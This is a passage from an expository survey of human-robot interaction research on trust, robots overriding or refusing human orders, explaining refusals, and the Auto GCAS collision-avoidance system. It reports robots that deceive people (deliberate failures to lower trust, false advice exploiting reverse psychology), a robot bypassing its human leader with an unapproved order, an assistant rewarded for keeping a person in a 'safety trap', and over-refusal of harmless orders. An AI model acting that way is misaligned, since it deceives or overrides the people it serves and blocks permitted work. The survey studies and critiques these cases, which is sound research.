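To test this, the researchers had 43 people do the online table task with the adaptive robot in two parts of two trials each. Between the parts, they reset the robot's estimate of the person's adaptability, so it started the second part by turning the table its own way again. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness and their own confidence that they could complete the task, both after the instructions and after each trial.

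As expected, the 23 people who kept their own orientation in the first part trusted the robot more at the end of it than at the start (p < 0.001), but only three of them (13%) switched in the second part. The 20 who had already switched stayed with the better orientation, so the share of people using it rose from 47% to 53%. Nikolaidis and colleagues found no significant difference between these shares using a chi-square test, which treats the two parts as if different people had done them. McNemar's test, which suits repeated measurements of the same people, gives p = 0.25.

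People's ratings before the first trial help explain why extra trust had so little effect. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional point of trust multiplied the odds of switching by about 4.6, and each additional point of self-confidence divided them by 5. Using both ratings, the model classified 74% of people correctly, compared with 53% for guessing that nobody would switch. The stubborn participants also became more self-confident during the first part (p = 0.033), presumably because they had just completed the task their own way. If these differences between people also hold for changes within one person, a one-point gain in both ratings would leave the odds of switching almost unchanged.

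In a second task, the person and the robot had to pass each other in a hallway. The researchers asked participants which side they preferred and gave the robot the same preference. Of 65 people who did only this task, 48% gave way. Another 58 carried the table first and then did the hallway task, again with the robot's estimate reset in between. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again in the hallway. One wrote that HERB "would eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction".

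Only half of the people who had adapted to the robot at the table adapted again in the hallway, about the same proportion as among newcomers. If adaptability were a stable trait, they should have adapted more often than newcomers, because the table task had already filtered out the most stubborn people. Of those who adapted at the table but not in the hallway, 29% explained that they were on the correct side, since people should walk on the right. Behaviour in the first task accounted for only 12% of the variation in the second, so a robot gains little by carrying its estimate of a person's adaptability, α, from one task to another.

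The comments suggest that people learned to keep insisting, but the numbers can't prove it, because people who insisted twice may just be stubborn. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that first worked with a robot that never yields.

Within a single task, past behaviour is a much better guide, and a robot with a memory could use it. With the invented table rewards of 11 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, one step of deadlock reduces the reward by about 0.5 points. A 13% chance of gaining 1 point adds only 0.13 points on average, so the robot should yield at once to anyone who insisted last time. It would then be obedient to that person, who would never experience the other plan.

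### Whether people learn to resist

In tests by Sagheb and colleagues, a self-driving car lost influence over people across 36 encounters, even though its strategy never shifted toward yielding. The car planned each encounter as a new game against a driver who would always respond in the same way. Online participants increasingly chose to pass it, while people in the driving simulator learned to anticipate and avoid its moves. This change did not occur at the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

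To address this, the researchers made robots harder to predict. In one version, they added a bonus to the robot's reward that grows with the person's uncertainty about what the robot is trying to do, measured by *entropy*. The entropy is 1 bit if the person considers two explanations equally likely, and 0.47 bits if they are 90% sure of one of them.

In one experiment, eleven people carried blocks across a room while a drone kept crossing their path. They met two versions of the drone 25 times each. One always backed off at the same distance, while the other sometimes backed off early and sometimes late. The varying version spent significantly less time reversing because people let it go first more often.

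In a driving simulator, 20 people met each of three self-driving cars 60 times. One car used a fixed model of the driver, another used the same model with random noise added to its movements, and the third planned for changes in drivers' strategies. By the end, only the third car still slowed people down on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection, so random movement was not enough to keep influencing drivers. Participants found the third car the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more than with the others.

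The drivers had a good reason to resist, because the car's reward increased as they slowed down, while they scored points for making progress. Someone who shares a goal with a robot may have less reason to look for ways around it, though the hallway participants resisted even with nothing at stake.

Unpredictability also conflicts with trust. The first question in the trust questionnaire that Chen and colleagues used is to what extent people can predict the robot's behaviour. Mun and colleagues try to balance unpredictability and trust in their merging car. Their model separates a driver's tactics, which change quickly, from the driver's belief about whether the car tends to give way, which changes slowly over many meetings. A driver who expects the car to give way drives more aggressively, much as some hallway participants would not give way because they expected HERB to move.

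The car's planner penalizes appearing easy to exploit and behaving erratically. A weight between 0 (only trust counts) and 1 (only influence counts) balances the two penalties. This car did about as well at the task as one that kept its influence by being unpredictable, and drivers trusted it significantly more.

### Planning around trust

Chen and colleagues' robot instead chooses the order of the work so that people are more willing to let it continue. In their table-clearing task, the person can step in and take any object themselves. The hidden variable in the robot's model is the person's trust, a number from 1 to 7, rather than their adaptability. The robot's actions change this number, so it can plan to raise trust before relying on it.

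The researchers learned the model from 222 people who did the task online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell more among people who had trusted the robot more. Trust stayed level or dropped slightly when the person intervened.

A second part of the model connects trust with behaviour. Trust determines *b*, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object. The probability that they let it continue is then

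1 / (1 + exp(−*v*)), where *v* = *b* × reward for success − (1 − *b*) × penalty for failure

With the points for this task (1, 2 or 3 for a success and 0, 4 or 9 lost for a failure), the formula gives these probabilities of letting the robot continue:

| Belief that the robot will succeed | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 70% | 67% | 55% | 35% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

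People who doubt the robot are nearly as likely as confident ones to let it clear a bottle, but they almost always stop it from clearing the glass. The best plan is therefore for the robot to clear the bottles first and the glass last, after the person has seen it succeed several times. A robot that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most points.

Chen and colleagues compared the two robots online with 201 people, 101 of whom had the trust-aware one, and then with a real arm and 20 people, ten for each robot. They report how much less often people intervened with the trust-aware robot:

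| | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 54% less | 31% less |
| Real robot | 100% less | 71% less |

With ten people per group, a 71% reduction means that seven people stopped the other robot at the glass and two stopped the trust-aware robot. Nobody stopped the trust-aware robot at the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly higher online (p = 0.006) and in the laboratory (p = 0.004).

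This robot doesn't need to override anyone. The person can take any object from it throughout the task, but the robot gives them less reason to. The approach does require some low-risk work on which the robot can show that it can be trusted. The table-carrying task has no such work, because the partners disagree from the first turn.

The experiments don't show that the robot has to estimate trust. Designers could program a robot to take the bottles first without estimating trust, but no group worked with one. The robot also succeeded every time, so each intervention was a mistake and fewer interventions always meant a better score. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the other robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust, which offset the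 effect of the extra interventions.

### When distrust raises the score

Planning around trust can also lead a robot to reduce it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try scores an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the person should step in. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, when people trusted it least and were most likely to stop it.

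The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and lowered the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The robot reached for the can first to see what the person would do. If the person let it continue, it inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, which made them more likely to take over at the glass. It averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The arm could not speak, so it could not warn anyone directly. A robot that can say it will probably drop the glass has much less reason to fail on purpose.

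Deception can go further when the robot gives advice. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. If there is a threat, the person loses 61 points with the gear and 110 without it. If there is no threat, the person loses 50 points with the gear and 6 without it. The person should therefore wear the gear when the probability of a threat is above 47%.

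In the simulation, trust is the share of the person's past experience with the robot that was good. Correct advice adds 10 to the good experience, and wrong advice adds 20 to the bad. The person follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement (the *disuse model*) or do the opposite of what it recommends (the *reverse psychology model*).

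Suppose the robot is sure that there is a threat, and the person's trust is 50/150, or 0.33. Under the reverse psychology model, the person puts on the gear with probability 0.33 if the robot recommends it and 0.67 if the robot recommends against it. The robot therefore recommends against it. When the person finds the threat, their trust falls to 50/170, or 0.29, and the same trick becomes more likely to work at the next site. The robot deceives the person, without having been programmed to, because it maximises the task score under a model in which distrustful people do the opposite of what it says.

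Guo and colleagues propose a *trust-seeking reward*, which adds a bonus whenever a recommendation turns out to be correct and so raises trust. At site *k*, the bonus is 80/(1 + exp(0.5*k*)), or about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.5 at the tenth. Because the bonus shrinks, the robot builds trust early and concentrates on the task later.

The bonus cost almost nothing when trust started at 0.67. With accurate sensors and a person who followed the reverse psychology model, the average score changed from −798 to −801, and final trust rose from 0.60 to 0.63. The results were very different when trust started at 0.33:

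| Robot | Score if the person does the opposite | Score if they use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the opposite, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Expects the opposite, with bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Expects own judgement, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

With a person who does the opposite, the bonus lowers the score by 65 points, or about 8%. It is also only partly effective, because final trust stays below the 0.48 reached by a robot with no reason to deceive anyone. Guo and colleagues found that the robot still manipulated people at the last site, where there was no future trust to gain.

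The robot's assumption about people matters at least as much as the bonus. If the person uses their own judgement, the deceptive robot scores 98 points less than the robot that expects this. It scores higher on average only if the probability of meeting someone who does the opposite of what it recommends is above 47%. The simulations involved no people, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. A designer could avoid the problem by forbidding the robot to recommend anything it believes to be wrong, but this would lower its score by up to 110 points with people who really do the opposite.

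### Repairing trust after a mistake or an unapproved action

Over months of work, a robot will sometimes fail or override someone wrongly. Most research on repairing trust concerns failures. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) fitted a model to the choices of 16 people, who each completed 60 trials of an online hospital task. In each trial, the person did a counting task and either sent a robot to deliver medicine on its own or steered it themselves. On its own, the robot succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a longer one that included what staff were doing about the problem, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

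The model treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. From people's choices, the researchers estimated how each event changed it:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

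Successful deliveries repaired trust better than any message, but slowly. Each had a 21% chance of restoring low trust, so it takes about five successes on average. Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust, probably because it shifted the blame, but Mangalindan and colleagues advise against it unless it is true.

The differences between messages are uncertain because there were at most about 60 failures for each message, even if people sent the robot in every trial. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so the study measured trust in a fleet of robots more than trust in one familiar partner.

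The scoring shows why more trust is not always better. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand always earned 30. Sending the robot was worth 12.5 points on average, and it needed to succeed 87% of the time to match steering by hand. Someone who cared only about this score should never have sent the robot, however good its explanation. But steering took time and effort, which may have justified sending the robot anyway.

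*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also found that repair depends on performance. The researchers measured trust before and after a success, a scripted failure and an apology in construction-style tasks. People felt better about the interaction after the robot's expressive apology, but the apology only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. They became less willing to give it work again after as few as two errors. The study recommends that a robot that makes repeated errors start asking for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback.

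An override can damage trust even when the robot performs well, because it takes a decision away from the person. Kroon's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Put Words into Action*, studied this with 30 people who each led two robots in a simulated search for injured victims. HelperBot took orders from the participant, while RescueBot searched independently and had to ask before using HelperBot. After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking the participant. The order served the mission, and its only fault was that it bypassed the person in charge.

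RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also gave up some authority by recommending actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let the participant forbid it from calling on HelperBot. Kroon measured trust three times with a 14-question scale:

| Repair | Before the unapproved order | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
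| Promise and less authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust did not recover in either group, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.15). Giving up authority may have made things worse. Kroon suggests the button reminded people of what RescueBot had done. It also created work, since participants who forbade the two robots to cooperate might have to help RescueBot themselves. Six of the 15 people with the button never pressed it.

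The figures are too noisy to settle the matter. Both groups had the same experience until the second measurement, yet trust fell by about six points in one and two in the other. The later gap between them was hardly any larger. The software also slowed during the task, from about a tenth of a second per simulation step to more than a second by the end, and several participants complained about slow robots. Every participant experienced both the unapproved order and some form of repair, so the study can't show how much trust the order itself destroyed or whether the promise prevented a larger loss.

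Reactions to the order varied widely. Some participants felt betrayed, while others liked RescueBot's initiative because it relieved them of some of the burden of leading. One wrote that the robots "only followed what they were told" and had apparently not noticed the unapproved order. Another had wanted to keep HelperBot when RescueBot took it, but did not think people needed full control as long as the robots kept them informed.

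## Refusing an order and explaining the refusal

Most of the robots described so far override a preference, such as which way to turn a table, and can give in a few steps later with little harm. With a direct order, a robot may not be able to refuse first and give in later. If someone tells a robot to stop searching just before a deadline, or to put a pallet in front of an emergency exit, the robot must either obey or refuse. If it refuses, it also needs to explain the refusal to that person.

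### When a deadline outranks an order

Schermerhorn and Scheutz ran a simulated space mission with ten students at Indiana University. In each four-minute run, the student searched a room for boxes of a certain colour, which stood for rocks, and solved the multiplication problems inside them. A robot had to send the results to an orbiting spacecraft before time ran out, or the mission failed. To do so, it needed a spot with a good signal, but it could measure the signal only where it stood. The student directed the robot by voice while solving the problems.

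The robot was a simulation, shown as a simple shape on a large screen, but the students believed they were controlling a real one in another room. A hidden helper typed in what the students said, so that nobody would mistake a speech-recognition error for a refusal.

Each student did three runs with each of two robots. One robot did nothing without an order. The other had three goals: obeying commands, finding a good place to transmit, and sending the data. When two goals called for conflicting actions, it pursued the one with the higher priority:

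priority = importance × urgency

A goal's priority is its importance multiplied by its urgency. Importance is the goal's expected benefit minus its costs, and urgency is a number between 0 and 1 that can rise as a deadline approaches. In this experiment, obeying had a fixed importance of 1,200 and a fixed urgency of 0.5, so its priority was always 600. Sending the data had a fixed importance of 1,600, but its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the four minutes. Its priority was 368 after two minutes and passed 600 after about 196 seconds. From then on, the robot would start transmitting even without an order.

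In the same way, the search for a transmission point eventually took priority over obeying orders. Schermerhorn and Scheutz say this happened after 150 seconds, but their published settings give about 190, so one of them may be a misprint. Once the search had priority, the robot refused any order that conflicted with it and explained why, for example by saying "Sorry, I cannot stop right now, I am trying to find a transmission location."

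The numbers the designers chose determine whether and when the robot stops obeying. If they had set the urgency of obeying at 0.65 instead of 0.5, its priority would have been 780, and neither of the other goals would have overtaken it. The rule also doesn't account for how likely the person is to be right. The robot at the fork in the earlier example weighed its sensor reading against the person's reliability, but this robot would refuse to stop late in the run even if the student had a good reason for the order.

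| Average per student | Robot with its own goals | Robot that waited for orders |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of three | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1–9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1–9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Was annoying" (1–9) | 2.7 | 4.8 |

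The differences in transmissions and commands are large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both). The other differences are less certain. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.055 for teamwork ratings and about 0.17 for correct answers.

Nine of the ten students gave at least one order that the robot refused, yet they rated the two robots as similarly disobedient. Schermerhorn and Scheutz conclude that people overlook disobedience when it helps the team. But the robot that carried out every order scored 4.7 for disobedience, when it should have scored close to 1. The students were probably rating something other than refusals, perhaps how hard it was to get either robot to do what they wanted.

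The comparison also mixes refusal with initiative. The robot that waited for orders never looked for a signal or started a transmission unless told to, so a busy student could easily forget about it until it was too late. A third robot that searched and transmitted on its own but stopped whenever the student told it to might have succeeded just as often. Without such a robot in the experiment, nobody can tell how much the refusals contributed. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to test a robot whose independent decisions harm the mission and one whose voice conveys urgency. They also planned to repeat the experiment with a physical robot, since people may be less relaxed about disobedience from a machine in the same room.

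### A game of orders and refusals

Hornig and Mirsky's Intelligent Disobedience Game models cases in which an order would hurt the person who gives it. The person proposes an action, and an assistant either allows it or blocks it. If the assistant blocks it, nothing changes and the person proposes again. The game ends when the person reaches the goal or comes to harm.

The assistant knows whether each action reaches the goal, causes harm or does neither. The person can recognise an action that reaches the goal at once but can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. A blind person with a guide dog is in a similar position: they know when they are at the right door, but not whether a car is coming. The two players score as follows:

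| Proposed action | Assistant obeys | Assistant blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Person 1, assistant 0 | Person 0, assistant −1 |
| Causes harm | Person −1, assistant −1 | Person 0, assistant 1 |
| Does neither | Both 0 | Person 0, assistant −1 |

In a one-step game, the assistant does best to block harmful actions and obey the rest. The person should propose an action that reaches the goal if there is one. Otherwise it doesn't matter what they propose, because the assistant will block anything harmful.

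With more steps, the scoring gives the assistant an incentive to keep the person away from the goal. In an invented example, a guide robot and its handler are walking to a café and reach a junction. The path on the right leads to the café. The path on the left goes through a gate that locks behind them, into a yard whose only other exit opens onto a motorway. In the yard, the handler keeps trying the exit, and the robot earns a point each time it blocks the attempt. After ten attempts it has ten points, whereas it would have earned none by taking the handler to the café.

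Hornig and Mirsky call such a place a *safety trap*. No action there reaches the goal, and every harmless action keeps the person inside. The person stays safe but never reaches the goal, while the assistant's score keeps growing.

They conclude that if both play optimally, the person still reaches the goal whenever it is reachable from the start. At the café door, the handler can repeat the order to go in, and the robot loses a point each time it refuses, so it does better to obey. To apply this pressure, the handler must choose actions that can still lead to the goal. Someone who doesn't know about the locked gate may order the robot to turn left, and the robot gains nothing by warning them. Because the turn is harmless, the robot loses no points by obeying, and it earns its points later.

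A designer could remove the incentive by giving the assistant 0 instead of 1 for a correct refusal. The assistant would still block harmful actions, because it loses a point for obeying them, but a trap would no longer be worth more than the café. A small bonus for arriving would then make the café the better choice. Hornig and Mirsky see an advantage in leaving out such a bonus, because the assistant can then focus on safety without knowing where the person wants to go. The café example suggests that an assistant without this knowledge can make worse choices.

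Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that two of the game's assumptions rarely hold on a real street. The first is that harmful actions stay harmful. Crossing the road may be dangerous now and safe in ten seconds, in which case a refusal is only a short delay. The second is that the assistant always correctly judges whether an action is harmful.

Mirsky argues more broadly that artificial teammates should be able to disobey, because a good teammate contributes something the others lack and a machine that only follows instructions can't contribute its better knowledge when it matters most. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had already given robots a procedure for judging individual commands, and Mirsky wants robots to judge the plan behind the command as well. The robot would keep a standing goal such as the handler's safety, interpret the current order, infer how the handler plans to carry it out,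 check that plan for conflicts, and then propose an alternative, ask a question or refuse. A guide robot might see that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they set off. Such a robot would also have spoken up before reaching the locked gate.

### How people judge a correct refusal

The guide-dog comparison suggests that people should welcome a refusal that protects them. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) tested this in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction* with a written story about two warehouse robots. Both robots first moved a pallet to an empty area as told. A worker then ordered each to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One robot replied "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused and explained that blocking the exit would violate safety regulations.

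The participants were unpaid volunteers from two US Navy research centres. The analysis includes the 55 who passed at least three of four attention checks, and each of them rated both robots:

| Measure | Range | Refused | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to rely on the robot | 1–7 | 4.38 | 2.86 |
| Trust in its performance | 0–5 | 4.27 | 3.62 |
| Trust in its morals | 0–5 | 4.26 | 3.46 |
| How often descriptions of a trusted robot apply | 11 steps | 9.63 | 8.63 |
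| "Trustworthy" | 0–5 | 3.75 | 2.84 |

All five differences are statistically significant. The intention to rely on the robot shows the largest difference relative to the spread of the answers, but 4.38 is only a little above the middle of that scale. The refusal didn't reduce participants' desire for a good way to monitor the robot's decisions, which was equally strong for both robots.

Participants rated the robot that refused as less predictable, by 0.76 steps on the 11-step scale. Briggs and Wasylyshyn had found the same drop in an earlier study. In this study the drop is small compared with the spread of the answers, and a paired t-test on the published figures gives p = 0.16. Ratings fell most clearly on "perform exactly as instructed" and "follows directions", as expected for a robot that has just refused an order.

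The adaptive robot's biggest gains on the trust scale were for providing appropriate information (4.16 steps) and feedback (2.69). This points to a weakness in the study's design. The obedient robot said only "Okay" and placed the pallet without mentioning the exit, so participants may have rated it lower for its silence as much as its obedience. Testing a robot that pointed out the exit and then let the worker decide would show how much of the extra trust comes from the refusal.

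Participants also knew more than the worker in the story. They had read that the spot was in front of an emergency exit, so they could see at once that the refusal was right. People usually give bad orders because they lack that kind of information, and at first they see only a robot that won't do what it is told.

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 participants played a firefighting game that lasted about 20 minutes. They could put out some fires alone but needed a robot's help with others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. It came back after 30 seconds and cooperated for the rest of the game.

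Right after the refusal, trust fell by a similar amount with or without the explanation. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average dropped from 8.1 to 4.3 without it and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.9 among players who had heard the reason, compared with 6.2 among the others (p = 0.026). Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed this benefit of explaining.

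The benefit was less clear on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so the questionnaire offers little evidence that explaining helped. "I'm busy" is also an unusually curt reply to someone fighting a fire, so some of the benefit on the 10-point scale may have come from courtesy rather than from the reason itself.

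### What the robot should say

A robot can refuse flatly, give a reason, express concern or offer an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) compared some of these options in *When Robots Say No* (a different paper with the same main title) while building a benchmark called Empathic Ethical Disobedience. They wrote ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order. In one, a supervisor asks the robot to carry a crate over its weight limit. The robot either lifts the crate anyway, says it is worried someone could get hurt, or says it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly.

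The 54 participants, most of them young people in Ukraine, each read all ten scenes, with one of the three responses chosen at random for each scene. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied. Trust differed little between the two kinds of refusal, averaging 6.11 when the robot expressed concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Participants rated the offer of an alternative as the safest response and the expression of concern as the most empathetic.

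Nobody rated a flat refusal, so we can't tell from these figures whether the concern or the alternative added anything to a plain "no". Offering a dolly has a practical advantage whatever people think of it, because the crate still gets moved. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) later suggested in *Beyond Justification* that refusals may seem more trustworthy if they include something constructive.

Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, ran an online experiment with 156 people about human and AI teammates. Explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but reduced trust in one that had lied. The robot in the threat-search simulation gave false advice because it expected people to do the opposite. If people found out that a robot had misled them in this way, an honest explanation could reduce their trust further.

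The content of the reason matters too. In the verbal version of the table task, some people doubted the robot's claim to know the best way of doing the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with research on driving, in which people preferred messages like "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them. A driver can see the obstacle, but the person at the table couldn't check the robot's claim. The robot also barely explained itself, since it said it was right without saying why. A message like "My sensor will be facing away from the door" would have given the person a reason to consider, but the researchers didn't test one.

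A robot's explanation may help even when people can't check it on the spot. Players in Webb and colleagues' study couldn't see anyone being evacuated, but the specific explanation still seems to have helped over the following minutes. The robot's return after half a minute was consistent with its explanation, which may have made the explanation more believable.

Sometimes a robot has several reasons to refuse an order. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked people to choose the best response to orders that broke a moral or social rule and also exceeded what the robot could do. They varied how serious each problem was, and their results suggest that the robot should always mention the broken rule. If a robot told to steal a safe says only that the safe is too heavy, it leaves open the possibility that it would steal a lighter one.

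Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a robot should match the tone of its refusal to the request, threatening the person's self-image in proportion to the seriousness of the violation. A worker who doesn't realise that a pallet would block an exit needs to be told so, without reproach, but someone who knowingly orders a robot to hurt a colleague can expect a much blunter answer.

### Mistaken refusals

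In the warehouse, the firefighting game and the ten risky scenes, the robot always had a good reason to refuse. Real robots will sometimes refuse harmless orders, and Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that such errors could make people trust a robot less than one that simply obeys. They were collecting data on this question in 2025 but don't appear to have published the results by December 2026.

Mistakes could easily make up most of a robot's refusals, because harmful orders are rare. Suppose one order in a hundred would cause harm, and the robot refuses 95% of harmful orders but also 5% of harmless ones (invented figures). Out of 1,000 orders, it correctly refuses nine or ten and wrongly refuses about 50, so roughly five out of six refusals are mistakes. For half its refusals to be correct, it would have to refuse fewer than 1% of harmless orders. This problem doesn't show up in Briggs and Wasylyshyn's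 story, because one order in two was dangerous.

Kuzmenko and Shvai did study unnecessary refusals, but only in simulation. Their benchmark is a simulated workplace in which a robot receives a series of orders and sees an imperfect estimate of each order's risk. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask a question or propose an alternative. The researchers compared simple rules with robots trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Three of their results, averaged over 100 runs, show the tradeoff:

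| Robot | Risky orders that ended in harm | Refusals per run | Refusals that were justified | Simulated trust (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 70.2% | 0 | None | 0.16 |
| Refuses above a fixed level of risk | 25.8% | 10.6 | 91% | 0.26 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 19.2 | 78% | 0.98 |

The trained robot almost eliminated harm by refusing orders nearly twice as often as the robot with a fixed limit. It also made about four unjustified refusals per run, compared with about one for the fixed-limit robot. Yet simulated trust in the trained robot was close to the maximum.

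A formula, not a person, produced the 0.98 trust rating. It adds to simulated trust after a safe outcome or an explained refusal and subtracts from it after harm. It adds the same amount for an explained refusal whether or not the order was dangerous, and it subtracts nothing for refusing a harmless order. A robot can therefore keep simulated trust high by refusing constantly and always giving a reason. Real people would probably lose patience with that robot, so the 0.98 doesn't measure how they would react to mistaken refusals.

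The simulation is more informative about the robots' decisions. Kuzmenko and Shvai tested four kinds of trained robot with unfamiliar simulated partners and less reliable information than in training, and the robots became both less safe and more obstructive. The share of risky orders that ended in harm rose from under 2% to 8–11%, and refusals rose from about 14–17 per run to 26–31.

One trained robot's harm rate under familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0% when it could no longer ask questions or propose alternatives. In the simulation, each question is assumed to halve the noise in the robot's estimate of risk, so it can resolve a doubtful case without refusing. Real people sometimes give unclear or wrong answers, so the actual benefit may differ. Still, a robot that is unsure about an order has good reason to ask before refusing if there is time.

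### Taking control from fighter pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) overrides the pilot when a fighter jet is diving towards the ground and there is no time for questions. It has been in service on F-16s since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

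The system is designed to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. These account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, perhaps because the pages date from different times.

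Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system even with lives at stake, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, an association of air safety investigators. They worried mainly that it would interfere when they had the aircraft under control. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust.

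The designers had anticipated this and worked from three principles, in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing crashes, the system's purpose, came last. The ranking implies that they would rather miss an occasional crash than keep taking control from pilots who didn't need help. They still aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.

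To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out how late a takeover must come for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft can still clear the ground is the *nuisance budget*. For example, if pilots always pull up with at least 1.5 seconds to spare, the system has those 1.5 seconds to act without interrupting a pilot who is about to pull up.

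This timing also deals with the problem of rare harmful orders. Pilots often dive towards the ground, and hardly any of those dives would end in a crash. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time the system acts, so a failure to do so is strong evidence that something is wrong. A robot that refuses an order as soon as it detects a possible danger doesn't have that evidence. Waiting works here because the recovery is quick. A robot that needs longer to prevent an accident would have to intervene while the person might still correct the mistake.

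Test pilots also valued two arrows on their display that move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system takes over. The arrows let the pilot see a takeover coming and avoid it. The manoeuvre was familiar because pilots learn to recover in the same way.

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of surveys and interviews with operational F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018:

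| Year | Pilots surveyed | Trust in the system | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | Varied widely, moderate at best | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | Very high among all pilots | About 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced a takeover. In the first year, errors made pilots uncertain about the system, and some units flew with it switched off. Technical information about what caused the errors helped. In the second year, trust rose after a video of the system saving a student pilot circulated, and by the third year the video was well known throughout the force. Pilots had also had more training and direct experience by then.

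Unwanted activations continued, and concern about a new kind grew in the second year, while trust was rising. By the third year, a fix was on its way, and pilots understood when the problem occurred and could do something about it. Lyons doesn't give the number of unwanted activations, so the number pilots put up with for each aircraft saved is unknown. The surveys also had no comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the video from that of training and familiarity.

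Auto GCAS has several advantages over a robot that refuses orders in a warehouse or at home. Its designers don't have to guess the pilot's goal, because no pilot wants to hit the ground. It takes over only briefly, and pilots can override it or switch it off beforehand. When a pilot is unconscious, there are no orders to refuse. Auto GCAS met early resistance despite these advantages, so designers of robots that intervene with less justification should expect at least as much.

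High trust can also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, using the arrows on the display to judge how much closer to the ground they can go.

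## Checking whose goal the robot supports

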